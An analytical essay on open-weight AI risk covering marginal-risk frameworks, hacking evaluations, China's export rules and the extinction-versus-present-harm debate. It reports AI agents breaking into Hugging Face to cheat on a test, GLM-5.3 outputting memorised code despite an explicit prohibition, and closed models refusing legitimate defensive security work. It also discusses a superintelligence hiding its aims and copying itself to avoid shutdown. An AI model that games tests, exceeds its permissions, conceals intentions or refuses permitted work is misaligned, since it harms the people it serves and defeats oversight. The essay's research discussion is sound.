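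If open release is responsible for attacks, they should also increase after the weights come out, rather than months earlier when closed models reached the same ability. Brockman's prediction about GLM-5.3 can be tested this way, since that model's weights were due at the end of August 2026. An open letter that he supports less directly, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread "in the coming months". The letter refers to models around the world, so an increase in attacks would fit its prediction even if open models contributed nothing to the increase.

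Two quiet years would be strong evidence against the prediction about hacking but almost no evidence about the risk of a pandemic, because biological attacks are too rare. If a release created a 1 percent chance each year of a mass-casualty attack, there would still be about a 98 percent chance of two years without one. Arrests, failed plots and controlled experiments with beginners would provide better evidence about the biological risk.

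## The case for keeping powerful models open

Defenders of open release argue that open-weight models add little to what criminals can already do, that people who protect computer systems need them, and that relying on closed models would give too much power to a few companies and governments. They also doubt that one country could stop the models from spreading. Few of them claim that the models are harmless. A person can accept any one of these four arguments and reject the others.

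Technology companies made several of the arguments for open models in their open letter of July 24, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed at first, and more than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

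Many signatories besides Nvidia would profit from this. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's business model can help predict its position on open weights. Dell sells servers, Meta and Mistral publish models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questions whether such support is genuine. Signing required little of them, since the letter does not commit anyone to publishing a model.

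### Measuring what open models add

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of open models. The 25 researchers came mostly from universities, but they included staff of Meta and Hugging Face. Their framework takes one kind of misuse at a time and has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, this might be an unskilled fraudster who has a model write personalised emails.
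2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much phishing would happen without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, either by increasing the number of attacks or by helping them get past those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could improve the defences, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

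Suppose, using invented figures, that fraudsters send a million phishing emails a month to one provider's customers, then increase that to 1.5 million because open models make the emails easier to write.

| Invented monthly figures | Without open models | With open models |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails sent | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Share stopped by filters | 98% | 98% |
| Emails that get through | 20,000 | 30,000 |

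The marginal risk is the remaining difference of 10,000 emails a month. If the models also write so well that filters stop only 97 percent, 45,000 emails get through and the difference rises to 25,000. A small drop in the share of emails that filters stop can therefore add more to the marginal risk than half a million extra emails.

The result also depends on what fraudsters could have done without open models. If they could have used closed models to write 400,000 of the extra emails, then 28,000 would have got through anyway, and open models add only 2,000. If better filters stop 99 percent of the emails with or without open models, the difference falls from 10,000 to 5,000. But that improvement counts as a benefit of open models only if the provider could not have made it without them.

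Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. A 2023 study of phishing, for example, described the fraudster clearly but did not examine whether open models could help emails get past email services' protections. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right.

In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and easily get around its safeguards. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan clarify in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a marginal risk need not be small.

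The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for such flaws, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks doubtful. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that AI agents could plausibly upset the balance, and that they themselves had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

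In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 post in his newsletter Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the marginal risk from open models is small. He points to past false alarms, recalling that people feared open models after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and again after GPT-4 in 2023, and that the fear passed both times. He also roughly estimates that a model on the scale of Anthropic's Mythos would need about 100 data-centre processors, costing around $10,000 a day. By that estimate, such a model would help the best attackers but be too expensive for the average teenager.

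That cost would stop most amateurs but not a successful gang. The US Justice Department links Scattered Spider, a group of young hackers, to over 100 intrusions and more than $100 million in ransom payments, according to Uren. Lambert accepts that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing a model becomes morally doubtful. He was also reassured by a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models, but the British AI Security Institute later measured a delay of only 4 to 7 months for hacking.

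### Small increases and shifting baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds: one without modern AI, and one that includes the riskiest models already available. If developers use the second, each release can change the baseline for the next, so every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The researchers found that companies' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

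OpenAI released gpt-oss after deciding that the models were not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, open or closed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this standard "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. A later developer using the same standard could count all of these models as part of the existing risk.

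*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "bad risk management policy" to judge open releases only against earlier ones. Competition could add to the problem. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, researchers at GovAI, a policy institute, warn that one company weakening its protections could lead many others to do the same.

A defender of the framework can reply that the right baseline depends on who is deciding. Suppose a second developer in the phishing example publishes an equally good model and fraudsters still send 1.5 million emails. Blocking only the second model would protect nobody, so its developer can fairly say that it adds no risk. A government deciding whether to allow both models should count all 10,000 extra emails. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, and developers could report results for both baselines.

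*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects on moral grounds, arguing that when everyone's lives are at stake, a developer cannot excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that others are doing the same. It favours coordination to avoid building any AI that poses unacceptable risks. Better reporting does not answer this objection, because a developer could report the total risk honestly and still add to it.

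Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their framework as a complete guide to whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers, and it excludes scenarios in which AI takes over. A low marginal risk of phishing therefore does not by itself show that a model is safe to publish.

### Defenders and the attack on Hugging Face

The open letter's signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe gives reasons to think defenders would gain more than attackers. Defenders are far more numerous, they have more processors, and they control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also argues that AI adds less to what skilled attackers can do, because they can already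 break into almost any organisation. That argument does not apply to unskilled attackers, who have the most to gain.

Supporters of open models often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, after which the company's staff turned to the open model GLM-5.2 because closed models refused to help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the closed providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They finished in hours work that usually takes days, and neither the attack data nor the login credentials in it left the company.

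Hugging Face later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the education company Coursera, calls the episode "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier" in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026). A closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had refused to help the victim, and an open model had provided the help. In a second letter, *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng describes a similar problem with OpenWorker, an AI agent he helped to build. His team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check the team's own code for security flaws, and both refused to do the full review. The team completed it with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

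These cases are good evidence that defenders benefit from having a capable model under their own control, but not that open models make the world safer overall, because they leave out what attackers gain from the same models. Ng also has an interest in the matter, since OpenWorker lets customers choose among models, including open ones. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, advising defenders to have a model ready on their own machines before an attack and adding that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

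Closed providers can avoid some of these refusals by vetting defenders. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models' hacking abilities (OpenAI, 2026). Vetting works best if organisations apply before they need help, and they must still send their data to the provider. Running an open model on their own hardware avoids both problems, but many small organisations lack the machines or staff to run a large one.

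### Whether defenders will keep up

Criminals can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to buy a tool, test it and train its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan expect most of the economy to adopt AI slowly, but they accept that attackers do not face the same delays. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be "at real risk".

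After someone finds a flaw, every organisation that uses the affected software still has to install the repair. In July 2026 the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days, and AI tools probably found many of them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that current arrangements often cannot keep up with the flaws people already report. It also notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the American cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

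Saxe replies that defenders have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing, and that attackers have been slow to adopt it too. AI that can write convincing scam messages has been available for years without transforming attackers' operations. But the weaknesses he wants defenders to fix include missing login protections and software with known flaws. Organisations have had remedies for these for years and have often not used them, so a strong motive may not be enough.

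Kapoor and Narayanan rely on public investment instead. They point out that free tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that defenders adopted them. They admit that earlier changes were painful, as in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They propose building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which was also their main approach to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*. This would include AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and schools, and rewards for people who report flaws. They concede that governments have so far done little of this. The argument that open models help defenders is therefore convincing for well-staffed companies, but for many hospitals and schools it depends on help they have not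 yet received.

### Concentrated power

If only closed models are available, their providers decide what everyone else may do with advanced AI. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards silently moved some users to a weaker model when their requests looked like attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that the company's real mistake was assuming the decision was "theirs to make". Konwinski co-founded Perplexity, which signed the open letter.

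Governments can use the same control. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable and Mythos, other countries saw that Washington could take away a model they had come to depend on. The Stimson Center adds that the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so it could be using safety measures to punish companies that displease it. The center still accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

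Open weights give people some protection from the decisions of developers and governments, because anyone who has saved a model can keep using it. Supporters of restriction worry about this same inability to undo a release. Users can also change the model's behaviour, so no single company decides for everyone what a model should refuse.

But open models may only shift the dependence elsewhere. A few companies publish the most capable ones, and if they stop, saved copies will fall behind newer models. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that open models would reduce concentration among processor suppliers. Saxe worries about a future in which 80 percent of the AI work in democracies runs on models that China's government indirectly controls. He therefore wants American companies to publish stronger models, even though this would also help attackers. His concern is a reason to prefer American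 open models to Chinese ones, but not evidence that publishing either is safe.

### Whether one country can stop the spread

Kapoor and Narayanan compare controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium that is very hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent because its basic methods are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. Lasting control would require governments to restrict open models and even access to capable closed ones, and to increase those restrictions as the technology improved. Lambert adds that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them while another country became the centre of the technology. Saxe thinks that stopping the spread would take more cooperation between the United States and China than the two have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

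All three arguments assume that someone else will keep publishing open weights, but China may stop. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models. The rules would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad but not using it through a Chinese company's website or app. They would therefore affect open-weight models most, because foreigners can run these models themselves.

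So far, Beijing has let Chinese companies keep releasing open models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is showing it could stop open releases but is not doing so now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in one speech, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

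If both countries imposed controls, the argument that controls are futile would be much weaker. Developers elsewhere could still publish models, but the strongest open models might fall further behind the closed ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

A country acting alone can still gain time. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions could gain a few months at most, and accept that testing models before release could help defenders prepare. They therefore object mainly to lasting controls.

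### What this view predicts

Supporters of open release expect attacks to change gradually, with criminals mostly getting faster at familiar methods. They don't expect the publication of a model's weights to cause a sudden jump in successful attacks. In July 2026, Saxe wrote that reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft fitted this pattern. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly expect dangerous abilities to become apparent while the damage is still small enough for people to respond.

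If open models favour defenders, attempted attacks could rise while the share that succeed falls. Organisations that use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses should suffer fewer break-ins than similar ones that do not. If the United States banned open models while China kept publishing them, attackers would probably have much the same tools, and foreign customers would probably turn towards Chinese models.

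Supporters of restriction expect serious attacks to increase after a dangerous model is released, and such an increase would count against this view. A few months without one would support it, but less strongly if few people could yet afford to run the model.

Kapoor and colleagues were much less reassuring about sexual images. They expected people to keep misusing image models that were already public, even if developers found better safeguards for new ones. Many of the public models can run on a phone.

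## The dispute over whether extinction risk or present harm comes first

People can agree about what open-weight models add to crime and still disagree about how much money and political effort to devote to reducing that harm. Some think stopping AI from wiping out humanity matters more than any crime committed with today's models. Others think the fear of extinction already draws too much attention away from the victims of fraud, extremism and sexual abuse. In the summer of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued for the first view and the counter-terrorism specialist Adam Hadley for the second, though neither wants to ban open-weight models now.

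### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander's main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. His August post on Astral Codex Ten advises people who share that worry not to campaign against open weights. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments seldom prepare for a disaster that people predict, but they react strongly after one happens. Alexander's examples are the September 11 attacks, Covid and the break-in at Hugging Face.
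2. Campaigning for action in advance uses up political goodwill, so people should do it only when waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late.
3. Criminals who misuse open models will cause limited harm before they can cause enormous harm, and governments will then act.
4. A hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so there would be no smaller disaster to react to.

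Alexander concludes that campaigners should save their effort for superintelligence, especially because the research needed to prepare for it could take years. They should publish their honest prediction about open models and do nothing else about them. They could still support good policies that happened to make open release harder, as long as they admitted that effect.

Alexander expects hackers using open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments to then panic and ban open-weight AI. He is more afraid of biological attacks, but notes that the median death toll of the non-state biological attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax might kill two, and he thinks that would be enough for the government to "ban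 everything".

He admits that accepting such deaths sounds callous. But he thinks the supporters of open weights are too strong to beat in advance, and that they have a point, since open models let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms.

A ban after the first attack would stop only later releases. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the model used in that attack is much weaker than one that could cause a catastrophe, and if governments act before anyone releases a model that strong.

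### Whether a warning would come

Alexander's own main counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI still gives attackers only modest help. In a hypothetical case where AI doubles attackers' effectiveness every two months, going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or 18 months. If attempts come at random, once every two years on average, there is a 47 percent chance of none in that time.

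He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If attempts rose to two a year, the chance of 18 months passing without one would fall to 5 percent. He also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough. This second reply is weaker because a government alarmed by hacking might restrict only models that are good at hacking. An attack is also a poor warning if investigators never learn that AI helped. They could miss this because running a model stripped of safeguards on a private computer leaves no records with a provider.

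Critics of extinction fears also dispute the claim that a superintelligence would give no warning. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. Others point out that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines could run the whole economy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into computer systems and copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to shut it down.

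They think intervening before anyone builds such a system is more promising, but developers would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory took part.

These replies work best for an AI that is already superhuman. A weaker system with hostile aims might act too early and fail, which would warn people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, not to seize power, but people did find out. Alexander's premise is therefore more convincing if AI improves suddenly than if it goes through years of clumsy misbehaviour.

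### Hadley's case for present harm

Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism and also runs an AI consultancy (CTC Sentinel, 2025), thinks leaders are worrying about a system that escapes human control while criminals already use AI for fraud, radicalisation and child sexual exploitation. He sees this as the reverse of the usual problem in risk management, which is getting leaders interested in severe but unlikely disasters. In a July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at the West Point military academy, he writes that an hour spent on a hypothesis is "an hour not spent on a harm that is already killing ...". He also writes that a small set of donors focused on catastrophic and existential risk provides much of the charitable money for AI safety.

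Hadley considers work on existential risk legitimate, but he sees little use in another international body for it. He would rather connect AI researchers with specialists in terrorism, fraud and child abuse, who could test models against common standards and publish the results.

He also argues that if the danger of extinction were as great as AI companies say, they would stop, or at least agree on how to slow down. They propose neither, so he concludes that they either overstate the risk or have let competition override their judgement. But if competition is the reason, the risk could be as large as they say. The criticism also does not apply to people outside the companies who have called for a pause. By September, OpenAI's president was at least discussing what a slowdown should cover.

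Hadley finds the field's priorities odd because he considers extinction very unlikely and thinks it far more likely that someone can strip the safeguards from a leading open model. But extinction is an outcome, while stripping a model is only a step that may not lead to harm. A fair comparison would multiply the probability of each harm by its size, which Hadley does not attempt. He also says that research on extinction receives billions of dollars, but cites no source. He argues more convincingly that a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether a model's safeguards can be removed, and work on that scale would take very little away from research on extinction.

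AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, also criticizes the focus on extinction. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" they get while existing models need governing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, is more suspicious. He thinks AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks, whereas American cigarette executives in 1953 responded to evidence against their product by calling for more research. Swoboda and colleagues answer that companies usually play down their products' dangers, since frightening politicians invites regulation. They also find little evidence that talk of extinction has displaced concern about present harm.

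Alexander and Hadley disagree about what happens once a harm becomes visible. Alexander expects a panic, while Hadley complains that officials neglect harms already happening on a large scale. Both could be right, because Alexander's examples are sudden shocks, whereas fraud and abuse hurt people one at a time. If so, waiting for governments to react might work for a spectacular attack but leave most of the victims Hadley is concerned about without help.

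### The value of the future

Alexander would put superintelligence first because it would come without warning. An older argument relies on the number of lives at stake. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, even if the person does not exist yet.

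Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild and have descendants for a billion years.

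If the Earth supported a billion people for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average. Bostrom estimates 10^52 lives if people settle space and future minds run on computers. He therefore recommends maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, though only as a rule of thumb, since he accepts that people have other moral aims.

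People who reject this arithmetic may have other reasons to prevent extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams thinks we owe loyalty to the shared human project of building a better society and gaining knowledge. Bostrom adds that people who are unsure what is valuable should want humanity to survive long enough to find out. These are good reasons to care about extinction, but they do not show that preventing it should come before everything else.

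### An illustration with expected lives

The expected number of lives saved is the number at stake multiplied by the chance of saving them. Suppose that extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, and that a project to reduce extinction risk costs the same as a programme certain to save 100 lives a year.

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Time for the other programme to save as many | Expected lives saved with Bostrom's 10^16 |
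|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 820 years | 100 billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 8 | 1 month | 10 million |

The figure of 82,000 is an average. The project makes no difference in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 and saves everyone in the remaining one.

If only people alive now count, the better choice depends on which row is right. The project saves more lives than one year of the other programme if it cuts the risk by more than about one in 82 million. Nobody can measure the effect of a research grant or a law that precisely, and an honest estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10,000. If Bostrom's future lives count too, the project saves far more lives in both rows.

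Preventing catastrophes can justify large sums even without counting future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley consider a $400 billion American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They judge that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, a low official figure, and discounting for the delay, they put the benefit at $646 billion.

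The programme would fail that conservative test if it cut the risk by only half as much, though Shulman and Thornley think the reduction is more likely to be 0.5 points. They allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the money would go towards preventing and detecting pandemics. They say the argument from future lives "overshoots", because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care for a tiny reduction in risk, which voters would not accept.

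### Tiny chances and a dangerous future

Some people distrust any argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a certain smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for a 0.1 percent lower chance that the ticket works. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is for an unimaginably long life and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

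Refusing to trade is also hard to defend, because at some point the person must turn down a vastly longer life to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to choose under uncertainty faces this problem. Anyone weighing small chances of extinction therefore has to either explain where to start ignoring them or accept some very strange gambles.

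Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions but disputes the calculation. Bostrom's tiny reduction is in the total risk of extinction over a billion years. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk would have to be no more than about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Starting from that level, achieving Bostrom's tiny reduction would mean cutting the risk per century about 100,000-fold and keeping it that low for ten million centuries.

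A high continuing risk also makes surviving any one danger less valuable, because another would probably end humanity soon afterwards. If the risk stayed at 20 percent a century, humanity could expect to last about four more centuries after surviving this one. With a billion people on Earth, that comes to 4 billion future lives, fewer than the number alive today. Thorstad applied the same reasoning to a proposed $250 billion investment in preventing biological catastrophes. In one version of the estimate, the cost of saving a year of life rose from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

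Defenders of Bostrom's ranking can reply that the danger may be temporary. Bostrom thinks an advanced civilisation would be much safer, because no disaster on one planet could destroy all its space colonies and superintelligent advisers could help it foresee threats. If he is right, getting through the next century would secure a very long future. But defenders who make this reply must believe that the risk is high now and will soon become permanently low.

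### Guesses as a basis for policy

Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that AI will cause extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), contrast this risk with car accidents, where insurers have records of many similar drivers, and asteroid strikes, which scientists can model with physics. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no theory that could be used to model it, so estimates of its probability are guesses.

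In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median specialist forecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent, and a quarter of the forecasters gave almost zero. These figures are old, but few participants had changed their minds after months of argument, even with money offered for persuading others. Track records don't help settle the disagreement either, because people can exaggerate very rare risks for a long time without hurting their scores.

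Kapoor and Narayanan think a government should not restrict open models on the basis of an estimate of extinction risk it cannot explain, because the restrictions would burden companies and individuals. They favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

Bostrom replies that a risk can be serious even if nobody can quantify it, just as a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. The lack of reliable estimates also counts against Hadley's confident claim that extinction is very unlikely. Alexander's argument needs less precision, since it assumes only that a takeover is a real possibility and would come without warning.

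### Duties to people already harmed

A person can accept all of Bostrom's figures and still think that some duties come first. Thorstad notes that some philosophers put pressing duties to people alive now, such as repairing past wrongs, ahead of improving the far future. Others deny that benefits to very many people can be added up to outweigh one person's serious claim. On such a view, if a company's carelessness helped someone make sexual images of a child, the company would have a duty to help that child, and funding research on extinction would not fulfill that duty.

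Counting lives also leaves out much of what worries Hadley. People who lose their savings or suffer sexual abuse usually survive, so a programme that protected thousands of people from these harms could score zero in the table above. Anyone comparing such a programme with a project to prevent extinction must decide how much suffering is as bad as a death.

But people alive now also have a claim to protection from being killed by AI, so duties to them do not always favour Hadley's priorities. Different people have different duties. The police must investigate child abuse whatever the risk of extinction, but a donor with no part in the abuse may be free to fund work on either problem.

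## What open models have changed in cyberattacks

Open-weight models can now help people break into computers, and few people dispute this. People disagree about whether the models create new attackers or mainly help existing criminals work faster.

In laboratory tests, the best open models have written working attacks on up-to-date software. But in real attacks where investigators know which model the attackers used, it has usually been a closed one.

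### How well open models do on hacking tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that a new open model most resembles in capability. AISI gave GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually take someone with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second comparison less because it has only a few simulated networks.

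The open models were also cheaper, which helps an attacker who wants to try many targets. GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15 on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for the closed model it resembled.

Epoch AI later put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, which overlaps with AISI's range, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, although Lambert predicted in Interconnects in April that the best open models would soon fall further behind closed ones in overall ability.

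The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 resembled Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test based on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Testers give the model the flawed software and its repair, and the model tries to build an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

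In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. The network has no defenders and no alarms that matter, and it contains a deliberate way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gives it access, but it never produced the most dangerous kind of browser exploit.

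### GLM-5.3

Before launching GLM-5.3 on August 14, Z.ai trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai said the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some about 40 years old.

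In September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough in April to restrict it to trusted defenders. By this measure, anyone could download a model with similar ability less than five months later.

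Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from concluding that Z.ai's safeguards are lax and its own are strong. It has less obvious reason to say that Z.ai's free model nearly equals one of its own. Other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

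The security research firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a more mixed review. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the firm's 13 simulated attacks, which drew on real incidents and required the model to plan several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar progress in December 2025 with GPT-5.2.

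The cheating occurred in separate tests, in which Irregular planted flaws in published software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal what the testers changed. The rules allowed this, and closed models do it too. But when Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory, the model repeatedly did so and reached the right answer that way.

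Memorised code makes a model look better at finding unknown flaws than it is. Memorisation matters less in the simulated attacks, where the model had to move through a network. It would also give little reassurance to the owners of widely used software that the model remembers well.

| Test | Open model | Similar closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
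| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, browser exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Under 5 months |
| Irregular, multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | 8 months |

The last two lags come from comparing release dates. In AISI's and Irregular's tests, open models were further behind on long attacks than on short, self-contained tasks. A long attack requires the model to recover from mistakes and keep to a plan, so a high score for finding flaws can exaggerate how much of a real break-in the model could carry out alone.

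### An experiment on Firefox

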